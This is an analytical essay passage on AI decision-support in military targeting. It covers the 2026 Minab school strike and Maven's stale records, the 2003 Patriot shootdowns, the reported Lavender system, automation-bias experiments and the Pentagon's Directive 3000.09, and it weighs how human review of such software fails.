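Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, and Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

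### Data, software, reliance and staffing

Several failures came together in Minab, and they call for different remedies.

| Part of the process | What reportedly went wrong | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database still listed the site as military, and the 2019 note was in an unconnected tool | Why later reviews of the building left the record unchanged |
| Software | Maven carried the wrong record forward and recommended the site | Whether anyone had asked Palantir for a check on old records |
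| Reliance | Staff assumed that Maven would flag stale data | How many staff believed this, and whether it changed what they checked |
| Staffing | Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it | Whether a review would have raised doubts about the site |

The error in the data came first, and correcting it would probably have been enough to get the site off the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been removed if anyone had identified it as a school. The other failures removed chances to discover the error. When the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County produced faulty scores, screeners could open the family's original records and see what the tool had misread. A planner in Tampa who looked only at the target record had no such way to check it, though new satellite images would have provided one.

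Staff reliance on the system is harder to establish than the data error. Experiments on automation bias compare decisions with and without wrong advice, but here the main evidence is officials' descriptions of what staff expected. Staff reportedly believed that the system performed a check that it did not, so they took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is slightly different from following a wrong recommendation.

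CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. According to the summary in Aydogan's (2026) *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for users to re-verify old records, but commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian version of the story, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the target list. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to two databases, MIDB and its partly AI-powered successor, MARS.

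Both accounts can be true, since staff using Maven may have expected a warning there while their commanders were overriding warnings in another program. The accounts still suggest different remedies. Adding a warning to Maven might help if nobody saw one, but if senior officers saw the warnings and proceeded anyway, they might have overridden another one too.

Many records were more than ten years old, so the alerts may have been too common to seem informative. Suppose that 1,000 fixed sites carried such an alert and five of them had become civilian. An officer who overrode an alert would be right 199 times in 200. But suppose also that striking a civilian site is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an hour of an analyst's time. An hour's check is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a site is civilian exceeds about 0.1%, and here that chance is 0.5%. Checking all the sites would take 1,000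 hours, or 20 hours each for 50 analysts.

CNN's sources said that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. This order was reasonable, since a missile launcher may move overnight. But a building will usually still be there next week, so commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list, although they would have lost some surprise.

The staffing cuts went well beyond Centcom. Bloomberg's sources said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. The teams' reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. They covered where civilians lived, whether any were present and whether a less dangerous strike was possible. The officials said it was unclear whether the review would have been enough, although mapping the surroundings seems a good way to discover a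 school.

### Who blames what

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

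After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. This suggests the software could have included such a check earlier. This account does not show how many wrong records the functions miss or how many false warnings they raise.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed humans, not AI. They argued that people had compiled the target list over decades and had missed changes visible in satellite images, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in more information than human-led systems and even an internet search could have revealed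 the school. That is plausible, but a system searches only where somebody has set it to search. He also published in March, months before the reports on stale-data alerts and on what staff expected of Maven. His sources are persuasive about where the error began, but they don't explain why nobody caught it later.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had breached its duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes. The people who plan and approve an attack are responsible for verifying the target, regardless of what they expected their software to do.

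The Pentagon says its investigation is continuing and has declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was responsible, said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Almost everything known about the decisions inside Centcom comes from anonymous officials, and readers cannot check it against documents. The changes to the site are much better established, because commercial satellite images show them. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that as of early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation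 was meant to replace this stage, and that the failures went back years.

The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that senior officials intended to delay the report at least until after the elections but had not made a final decision on timing. Both chambers of Congress were considering measures to force its release. By 4 December 2026, no news of a release had appeared.

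### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules were too broad, the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the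 aircraft as its flight path changed.

Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 detected a Patriot radar locking on to it, and its pilot destroyed the radar without hurting anyone. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the second shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). The crew received an order to make their launchers ready while their superiors assessed what looked like a ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire, although the people in charge thought they had not yet decided whether to fire.

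The US Defense Science Board's 2005 review noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the system had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine true ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then have concerned friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

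Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring highly automated systems and that short training courses do not give them the expertise to overrule one. The Patriot crews had a minute to decide, with an incomplete picture of the sky. But time pressure alone does not explain why people fail to question a system, because the planners of the Minab strike had days and could have ordered new images.

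### Lavender and the Israeli military's response

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that he said the Israeli military used in Gaza. His account rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then allowed staff to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence in each case. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

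The 90% is a positive predictive value (PPV), because the officers checked people the system had already marked. If it applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have had no such affiliation. The PPV probably varied, since the sources said that the threshold moved during the war, and a lower threshold usually lowers the PPV. The officers also checked Lavender's output against other intelligence, which could share its errors. Membership of an armed group does not by itself determine whether killing someone at home with his family is lawful.

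Checking a target's sex catches an error only when the system has selected a woman. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers, relatives of militants or men who shared a militant's name. Most of them would pass the check. If the sources are right, a human approved every strike but could have caught few of the mistakes.

The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement to *The Guardian*, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions.

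The two sides partly disagree about what the software does, but the more important dispute is about how the analysts used it. A database that cross-references sources can function as a target list if staff adopt its results without checking them, much as the SCHUFA credit score became a decision because lenders followed it so closely. Only the analysts' records, including how often they rejected a marked person and why, could settle how they used the software, and the military has not published them.

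### Experiments on automation bias in national security

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance in an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser's competence.

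People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser sounded also affected how often people changed their answers.

If the pattern held in the armed forces, a short introductory course could move users from mild distrust to overreliance, which would matter for a platform that adds thousands of users in a few months. But the participants were members of the public with no training in aircraft recognition, and no lives were at stake, so the experiment cannot show how a trained targeting team behaves. It also tested advice on a single image, whereas the staff in the Minab case reportedly misjudged which checks the software performed.

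Researchers have often asked officers what they think of AI instead of measuring their decisions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at American war colleges and found that some supported adopting AI-enabled capabilities they did not trust. In Hood's experiments, however, what experienced professionals said about their reliance did not match their choices. Attitude surveys are therefore weak evidence of how often officers would accept a wrong target. A better study would give targeting teams realistic files that include a few wrong records, and count how many of the wrong records they approve with and without the software.

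### Whether faster analysis protects civilians

People make disastrous targeting errors without any recommendation from AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system recorded it climbing.

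Software could prevent some such errors. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), propose tools that warn of civilians entering an area, identify changes since planners estimated the likely harm, and detect when operators have confused one vehicle with another. Software could also compare every building on a target list with recent images, which would take analysts far longer. In Minab, the fence, the separate entrance and the playground had been visible for years, so such a comparison might have saved the school.

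The opposing argument is that commanders may use the time saved to strike more targets. Suppose a command strikes 200 targets and 2% of the strikes are mistakes, which makes four mistakes. New software halves the error rate to 1% but lets the command strike 1,000 targets, so it makes ten mistakes, and more civilians die even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. If the command had still struck only 200 targets, the software would have prevented two mistakes.

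Speed can also make human approval a formality. An officer who approves a target after seeing only a location, a label and a recommended weapon has little chance of discovering that the label is wrong. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". Adding reviewers would not solve this if they all saw the same summary.

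Both arguments depend on how a command uses the hours it saves, which it can decide in advance. It could require a recent image of every fixed site, or limit the first day's list to what its analysts can recheck. It could also test its approval process before a war by adding sites it knows have become schools or clinics to a practice list, with their old records attached, and counting how many are approved. The exercise would need the same deadlines as a real operation, since commanders reportedly set the Minab warnings aside to save time.

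### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum review time. Weapons with autonomous functions must also go through rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt.

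The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, which describes much of Patriot's work. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds, tracks and prioritises possible targets for it.

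The directive therefore applies to decision support mainly when the software is part of a weapon. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a platform that helps staff compile a target list is ordinarily not one. If the military connected Maven to a weapon that attacked targets chosen by the software, without an operator selecting them, the combination would fall under the rules for autonomous weapons.

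In Minab, people approved the target and launched the missiles, so the strike would not have needed the senior review, even though the record was wrong. The law of armed conflict, the procedures for vetting targets and the Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm matter more in such a case. That instruction requires commands to map and reduce the danger to civilians, but by February 2026 Centcom had only one person left on its team for this work.
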